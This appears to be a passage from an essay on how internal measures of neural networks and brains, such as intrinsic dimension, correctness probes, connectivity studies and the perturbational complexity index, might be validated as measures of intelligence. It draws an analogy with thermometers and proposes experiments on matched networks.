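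Intrinsic dimension applies a similar idea to activations. It is the number of independent quantities needed to specify a point in a set, however many coordinates the points have. Suppose a network processes pictures of a clock with one hand. Each picture might produce 4,096 activations, which together define one point. If the activations depend smoothly on the hand's angle alone, the points lie on a loop, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1. A researcher can estimate the dimension by counting the points within a given radius of one point. Doubling the radius doubles the count if the dimension is 1 and quadruples it if the dimension is 2.

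A low dimension could mean that the network has found the few quantities that matter, as Nanda and colleagues' network did for modular addition. But a network that produces the same activations for every input has a dimension of 0. The coefficient has the same weakness, because a network that has learned almost nothing may also have very few weights that matter. Both numbers describe how simple a network is, so someone still has to check that its answers are right.

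In *Information Structure in Mappings*, Conklin (2025) measures the structure of representations in models with up to 12 billion parameters and notes that in some contexts no existing internal measure predicts what a model does.

### Predicting a right answer before the model writes it

Probes offer more encouraging results for language models, although they predict only whether one model will get a particular question right, not how whole models rank. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of open models after they had read a question but before they began to answer, and trained linear probes on these activations to predict whether the answer would be correct.

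A simple way to build such a probe is to average the activations for questions the model got right, average those for questions it got wrong, and subtract the second average from the first to get a direction. With two activations per question, suppose the averages are (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first activation affects the prediction, and the midpoint between the averages is at 2. If a new question produces (2.5, 4), the probe predicts a correct answer because 2.5 is above 2.

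The models came from three families and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on general trivia also worked on other sets of knowledge questions. They outperformed both predictors without access to the activations and the models' own statements of confidence. When a model answered "I don't know", the probe had usually given it a low score. So the activations contain some information about the model's chances of answering correctly that the model doesn't reliably state. However, all of these datasets test knowledge, and recognising a familiar topic is different from recognising a problem one can solve.

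A probe might also just detect hard questions. If a question mentions an obscure medieval treaty, most models will get it wrong, and a reader could guess this from the words alone. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) therefore compares its probes with two other predictors, one that uses only the words in the prompt and one that uses only the prompt's length. A probe has to beat both before its success is evidence about the model's internal state.

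*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses probes to test whether a model answering multiple-choice questions represents each option as right or wrong while it is still reading the options, and whether it represents the winning option before it names a letter. The questions come from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's ARC.

Even a perfect probe of this kind would not measure how capable a model is. For the table of 10,000 sums, checking whether it contains an entry for the two numbers perfectly predicts whether it will succeed. A model that got only one question in ten right could have an equally good probe, if its activations always differed when it was about to succeed. Researchers also have to mark many of the model's answers to train the probe, and start again for a different model because its activations mean something else.

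*LUMOS* (2026) uses a probe to score a model's knowledge, and presents this score as independent of the model's final output. Given a question and a proposed answer, the probe estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The score is the average of these estimates over the correct answers in a test set, so a probe that gave every answer a probability of 1 would produce a perfect score. *LUMOS* reduces this risk by also training the probe on wrong answers and choosing the layer that best separates right answers from wrong ones. Still, one model could score higher than another because its probe assigns higher probabilities to right and wrong answers alike. The score would be easier to trust if it also took into account how often the probe rates wrong answers as correct.

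## How could an internal measure of intelligence be validated?

Researchers judge sharpness, power-law exponents and probes by how well they match accuracy. That makes sense for predicting accuracy, but it is a problem for validating an internal measure of intelligence. There is little reason to compute a measure that always agrees with test scores, and when the two disagree, past agreement is a poor reason to trust the measure over the tests.

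Suppose a measure agrees with the test for 95 networks out of 100 and rates the other five much higher than their scores suggest. Those five might be capable networks that did badly for some irrelevant reason, or the measure might be mistaken, and we can't tell which from the 95 agreements.

### From felt warmth to thermometers

Psychologists treat this as a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property its users say it measures. Besides agreeing with an existing test, a valid measure should be unaffected by things unrelated to the property, and it should change when theory predicts that the property changes.

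Thermometers once had the same problem. People already judged warmth by touch, and nobody would have accepted an instrument that gave a higher reading for snow than for hot soup. People now trust thermometers over touch because touch is less consistent. If someone holds one hand in cold water and the other in hot water for a minute, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second, but a thermometer gives the same reading whichever hand holds it.

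Consistency wasn't enough to validate a thermometer. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at two fixed points can differ by several degrees in between, because the two liquids expand differently. To decide which was more accurate, physicists needed a theory that connected temperature with the expansion of gases and the flow of heat. With that theory, they could justify preferring one reading to another without relying on touch.

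An internal measure of intelligence could develop much as the thermometer did. It would have to agree with existing tests in clear cases, then help to correct them where they contradict one another. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent on the same games look rather like such a contradiction, as when the same bowl of water feels warm to one hand and cool to the other. But the comparison may be too optimistic, because temperature turned out to be a single quantity, and intelligence may be several things that usually go together.

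### Predicting test scores from brain scans

The human brain is the obvious place to try this, because psychologists have well-established tests and neuroscientists have internal measures. People who do well on one mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as memory or puzzles. Psychologists summarise what the scores have in common as a general factor, g. This factor might reflect one property of the brain, or it might arise because different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right, but an internal measure might help.

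Most of the relevant studies use functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Researchers scan people at rest and calculate how closely activity in each pair of brain regions rises and falls together, a measure called functional connectivity. Finn, Shen and colleagues (2015) found in *Functional connectome fingerprinting* that a person's pattern of connections is distinctive enough to identify them. Scientific American's *"Brainprints" Pick Out an Individual from the Crowd* reports an accuracy of up to 99 per cent among 126 healthy young adults.

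Finn and colleagues also used the connections to predict fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which they measured with a short set of pattern puzzles. They predicted each person's score with a model built from everyone else's data. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.50, but it was lower in later analyses of larger samples from the same project.

| Test of intelligence | Analysis | People | Correlation |
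|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern puzzles | Finn and colleagues' original | 118 | 0.50 |
| Pattern puzzles | The same team, with more people | 606 | 0.22 |
| Pattern puzzles | Similar method, stricter controls | 884 | 0.09 |
| Pattern puzzles | Better method, stricter controls | 884 | 0.26 |
| Ten varied tasks, combined into g | Better method, stricter controls | 884 | 0.46 |

The analyses of 884 people used up to an hour of scans per person and 64,620 connections among 360 brain regions. They removed the effects of age, sex, brain size and head movement. Because many participants were siblings, they also tested each model on families that were not in its training data. People with lower scores moved more in the scanner, and people whose images came from an older version of the scanner's software happened to score slightly lower. Without the controls, a model could have predicted intelligence partly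 from head movement and software version.

Connectivity's correlation with intelligence rose from 0.26 for puzzle scores to 0.46 for g because g came from a better test of intelligence, as the scans and the method stayed the same. A short puzzle test typically correlates with g at 0.50 to 0.71. If connectivity predicts g at 0.46 and has no other link with the puzzles, it should predict puzzle scores at between 0.23 and 0.33, and the actual figure of 0.26 is in that range. A poor behavioural test can therefore make an internal measure look worse than it is.

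Even a correlation of 0.46 is modest, accounting for about a fifth of the variation in g. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so guessing that everybody is average would typically be off by 15 points. Using the scan would reduce the typical error to about 13 points, which is still too large to justify overruling an intelligence test.

Later studies support a real but limited link between brain connectivity and intelligence. *Brain connectivity fingerprinting and behavioural prediction rest on distinct functional systems* reports a correlation of 0.22 for fluid intelligence in 318 people. *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies* reports that fine-grained connections at rest account for 19.8 per cent of the variation in general intelligence, compared with 8.1 per cent for coarse ones. Fine-grained connections account for even more of the variation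 when people are scanned while performing tasks.

*Choosing explanation over performance* analysed 884 people and found that brain connectivity predicted general intelligence best, followed by crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge and skills) and then fluid intelligence (raw problem-solving ability). Connectivity may partly reflect what people have learned. The analysis didn't adjust for education, on the grounds that education is partly a result of intelligence. Subasioglu and Subasioglu's objection that test scores mix capacity with exposure therefore applies to brain scans too.

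### Are cleverer brains closer to criticality?

Connectivity at rest is a kind of average over time, so it reveals little about how one brain state leads to the next. *Closer to critical resting-state neural dynamics in individuals with higher fluid intelligence* (Ezaki, Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) tested a claim much nearer to Chae's, that people whose brain activity is closer to a critical state are more intelligent.

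They took existing scans of 138 adults at rest and worked out whether each of 264 regions was more or less active than a threshold at each moment. They then fitted a model that physicists use for magnets, in which each unit is either up or down and influences the others. In one phase of the model, the units flip more or less at random. In another, the spin-glass phase, they freeze into a disordered pattern. Everyone's brain activity was in the random phase, some way short of the boundary between the two. To measure how close each person was, Ezaki and colleagues used the spin-glass susceptibility, which is essentially

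susceptibility = sum of squared covariances between regions ÷ number of regions

The measure correlated at 0.24 with performance IQ, which reflects fluid intelligence, and at 0.06 with verbal IQ, which reflects knowledge of words. This difference is encouraging because a measure of reasoning should correlate less with vocabulary than with fluid intelligence.

But the susceptibility doesn't depend on the order of events. Shuffling all 258 images from one person's scan would destroy the trajectory and leave every covariance unchanged. Ezaki and colleagues acknowledge that random data with the same covariances gave similar results. Their main finding is therefore that regions vary together more strongly in people with higher performance IQ, which could be true for many reasons besides criticality.

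Their second measure does depend on order. It describes how long fluctuations persist, much like the Hurst exponent that Ugail and Howard calculated for GPT-2. The correlation between this second measure and performance IQ was 0.29, which is better evidence for a link between intelligence and internal dynamics than the result in the paper's title. Together, the two measures explained about 11 per cent of the variation in performance IQ.

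Other dynamical studies have linked higher intelligence to both flexibility and stability. In *Metastable neural dynamics underlies cognitive performance across multiple behavioural paradigms*, people whose brains explored a wider range of network states at rest had higher fluid intelligence. *Higher general intelligence is associated with stable, efficient, and typical dynamic functional brain connectivity patterns* (Ng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) emphasises stability instead. Both results could be correct, since the studies measure different things. But if researchers can choose which property counts as a sign of intelligence after seeing the results, they can explain almost any finding. *Intelligence is associated with the modular structure of intrinsic brain networks* (Hilger, Ekman and colleagues, 2017) found no link in 309 people between intelligence and the number or size of the brain's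 modules, though some measures of individual regions did show one.

### How many brains are enough?

In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) explain why early results in this field tend to shrink. They used three collections of brain scans from a total of about 50,000 people. In their main sample of 3,928 children, the median correlation between a single brain feature, such as one connection, and a trait such as cognitive ability was 0.01, and the largest that held up in new data was 0.16.

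Published brain imaging studies have a median sample of about 25 people. Marek and colleagues found that at that size, the 99 per cent confidence interval for a correlation was plus or minus 0.52. With fewer than 500 people, only about 5 per cent of the associations replicated. Journals make this worse if they prefer striking results, because striking results from small studies are usually exaggerated.

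A rough rule gives the sample needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

people needed ≈ 7.8 ÷ r²

Detecting a correlation of 0.06 requires about 2,200 people, which matches Marek and colleagues' figure. A correlation of 0.24 requires about 135, and one of 0.46 about 37. Ezaki and colleagues therefore had enough people to detect the effect they report, if it really is that large. These figures apply only when researchers test one measure. Testing thousands requires a stricter threshold and many more people.

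Models that combine many connections do better than single features. Marek and colleagues' best result was a correlation of 0.39, for crystallised intelligence. *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (Spisak, Bingel and Wager, 2023) replies that combined models don't always need thousands of people. Marek and colleagues recommend studies that follow the same person over time or change something in the brain, since these often find larger effects. The best-validated internal measure of a mental property relies on changing something in the brain.

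### An index that can overrule behaviour

*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, Gosseries and colleagues, 2013) introduced the perturbational complexity index, which is computed from the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. A coil held against the head delivers the pulse, and electrodes on the scalp record the response for about a third of a second. Software estimates which parts of the cortex respond at each moment and discards activity that the pulse did not reliably cause. The result is a grid of zeros and ones, with places in the cortex along one side and times along the other.

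The index measures how hard the grid is to compress, adjusted for how much activity it contains. It is low when the same slow wave spreads everywhere, because a short description is enough, and higher when different areas respond at different times and the description has to be longer.

*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016) first tested the index on 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could report whether they had been conscious. The unconscious states were dreamless sleep and anaesthesia with propofol, midazolam or xenon. The conscious states were wakefulness, dreaming and anaesthesia with ketamine, which makes people unresponsive but gives them vivid experiences they can describe later. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious states from the unconscious ones without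 error.

They then applied the same cutoff to 81 patients who could not communicate. Of these, 38 were minimally conscious, meaning they showed faint or inconsistent signs of awareness, and 36 of them had a high index. The other 43 were in a vegetative state and showed no such signs, but nine of them also had a high index. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that these nine may have been capable of consciousness but unable to show it.

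In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) repeated the test in Moscow with the same cutoff. The researchers who analysed the recordings didn't know the diagnoses. The index was high in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and in 4 of 11 who showed only reflexes. Six months later, one of those four had begun to show signs of awareness, two had not improved, and the fourth patient's outcome was unknown. Three outcomes are too few to show whether the index was right about these patients, and there were no outcomes for patients with a low index to compare them with.

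According to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, the method isn't easy to use routinely because it needs at least 60 electrodes and complex analysis, although a faster version detects nearly as many minimally conscious patients.

### What would play the part of the known cases?

Dreaming and ketamine were the most informative conditions because people in them can be conscious without showing it in their behaviour. A dreamer lies as still as someone in dreamless sleep, but can describe the dream after waking. Researchers could therefore use later reports to check the index in cases where behaviour at the time was misleading. When the index then disagreed with a patient's behaviour, it had already been right in similar cases.

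Researchers can check a measure of consciousness against people's reports of their dreams, but a person can't settle how intelligent she was last night by remembering it. The perturbational complexity index also gives a cutoff for whether consciousness is present, while most people think of intelligence as a matter of degree. In Sinitsyn and colleagues' study, minimally conscious patients with more complex behaviour didn't have a significantly higher index than those with simpler behaviour.

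Researchers can build artificial networks to order, which they can't do with brains. Some of the known cases could therefore come from networks whose abilities are clear from how they were built.

| Reference case | How researchers know the answer | What a valid measure should show |
|---|---|---|
| A point rotating on a sphere | It performs no task | A very low value |
| A network trained on randomly labelled images | There is no rule to learn, so it must have memorised the labels | A low value, despite perfect training accuracy |
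| Nanda and colleagues' network, early and late in training | They worked out its method | A higher value once the general method has formed |
| An able network with its output layer scrambled | Restoring the layer restores the right answers | The same value as before |

The scrambled network is the closest case to a dreaming person. Its answers are nonsense, but it still has the ability, which anyone can confirm by undoing the scrambling. If it generates a long text, its own nonsense becomes part of its input, which would change its later activations. A fair test would therefore give the scrambled and intact networks the same text to process.

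These cases cover the bottom of the scale much better than the top. A rotating point clearly isn't intelligent, but the only uncontroversial examples of general intelligence are people. Their brains work very differently from language models, whereas Casarotto and colleagues only had to extend their measure from healthy brains to injured ones. *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026), a preprint, argues that evaluation becomes less reliable as evaluators and the systems they evaluate have less in common. If so, an internal measure would be hardest to calibrate for unfamiliar systems, where it would be most useful.

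Thermometer makers had a similar difficulty with furnaces, which melt ordinary thermometers. They developed other instruments and checked them against the old ones at temperatures where both worked. Researchers could likewise extend an internal measure in small steps from one kind of network to the next, with some overlap each time, although nobody knows whether this would work as far as a brain.

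### Matching networks on what they can do now

A test of the structural view has to involve networks that look equally able and differ inside. The following design would provide one.

Researchers would first train several hundred networks with the same architecture, varying the random starting weights, the order of the examples and the training settings. They would then test the networks on a wide range of new questions and keep only those with the same scores at every level of difficulty. Dhar and colleagues recommend plotting success against difficulty because two models can have the same average score while one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails only trivial ones.

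Next, the researchers would record the internal measure for every network and publish the results with a list of new tasks and a prediction. They would then teach each network the tasks, using the same examples, and count how many examples it needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy. They would also check whether learning one task helped with another. If the measure captures something about intelligence that present scores miss, networks with higher values should learn faster.

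Publishing the tasks and prediction in advance prevents researchers from choosing tasks that happen to favour the measure. Networks that share training data should also be kept together when the data are split for fitting and testing, as siblings were in the brain study. By the rule for sample sizes, about 135 independent networks would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.24. Frontier models are too expensive for a study of this size, but small networks are affordable and certainly cheaper than brain scans, which cost roughly 1,000 dollars an hour.

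The internal measure should also predict later learning better than simpler measures do. One simpler measure is how confidently each network gives its present answers, since Nanda and colleagues' measures detected hidden progress from output scores alone. Another is how much each network learns from a ten-minute lesson. If that predicts later learning as well as the internal measure does, a tester has no practical need to look inside the network.

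A positive result would support the evidential claim that internal organisation is a guide to intelligence. A negative result would count against the particular measure but not necessarily against the structural view, because the researchers might have measured the wrong thing. But if several well-motivated measures failed, it would be hard to believe that structure matters much beyond what present scores already show. Kumar and colleagues' idea about fractured representations is a good candidate for the test because it already implies that some networks should have more difficulty with new tasks.

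Someone could still claim that a system's structure makes it intelligent even if that structure never affects what the system can do or learn. The unfolding argument shows that no result would count against this claim.

### Changing the structure

Even a strong correlation could have a common cause. Longer training, for example, might raise the measure and speed up later learning without either affecting the other. Researchers should therefore change the measured structure directly and see whether ability changes. If the measure is valid, lowering it should slow the network's learning and raising it should speed it up. Researchers should also make equally large changes elsewhere in the network as a control, because almost any damage makes a network worse.

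Some measures would fail validation immediately. For example, rescaling a network's layers can change the weighted power-law exponent without changing any of the network's answers, so a change in the exponent need not reflect a change in intelligence.

A stricter test would train a network solely to score well on the measure. If intelligence consists in the measured structure, the network should then learn new tasks unusually well. This experiment is unnecessary for Chae's W_slow because a simple rotation already scores close to the maximum.

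The Davies–Bouldin index, which is low when a network represents images of the same class in similar ways, would probably do no better. A network with enough weights could reach a perfect score of zero by sending all the training images in each class to the same point, even if the labels were random. With random labels, it would have memorised the training images without learning anything that applies to new ones.

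A measure that fails this experiment can't be what intelligence is, but it may still be good evidence of intelligence in networks that nobody trained to score well on it. Likewise, holding a match under a thermometer raises the reading without warming the house, but the thermometer is still useful when kept away from matches.

If investors or regulators began to rely on an internal measure, companies would have a reason to train for it. By Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop working once people make it a target. This can happen even if no one intends it, because a company that trains twenty models and keeps the one with the highest value is selecting for the measure, along with any flaws in it. Benchmarks have the same problem, but people can read the questions and answers and notice when something is odd. With an obscure statistic of the activations, they might not notice for a long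 time. Evaluators would have to keep checking that the measure still predicted learning in each new generation of models.

### Would success refute the behavioural view?

Even if a measure passes all these tests, a defender of the behavioural view can reply that it is only a good predictor of behaviour. On this view, the matched networks did differ in behaviour, because learning is behaviour too, and the testers had not yet measured it. Relatedly, Dhar and colleagues say that a hidden property called intelligence adds nothing to the observable curve of success against difficulty.

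The structuralist can fairly reply that whatever made one network learn faster later was already inside it, since the curves were the same when the researchers recorded the measure. Later results show that it learned faster, but the structure would explain why and would help researchers predict how it would do on tasks that nobody had thought of. Similarly, someone could learn separately that a hot day melts butter, swells balloons and speeds up crickets, but understanding temperature would connect these facts and help them look for others.

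The behaviourist can accept all of this and still say that what explains an ability is different from the ability, just as a car's engine explains its speed but is not the speed itself. This seems right, so the experiments bear much more directly on the evidential and measurement claims than on the constitutive one.

The example of temperature doesn't settle the matter for either side. In a simple gas, temperature corresponds to the average energy of the molecules' motion, which seems to support the structuralist. However, a gas, a block of iron and a bath of radiation can all have the same temperature although their parts behave very differently, and the usual test for equal temperature is that no heat flows between them when they are in contact. Both facts strongly support the behaviourist.
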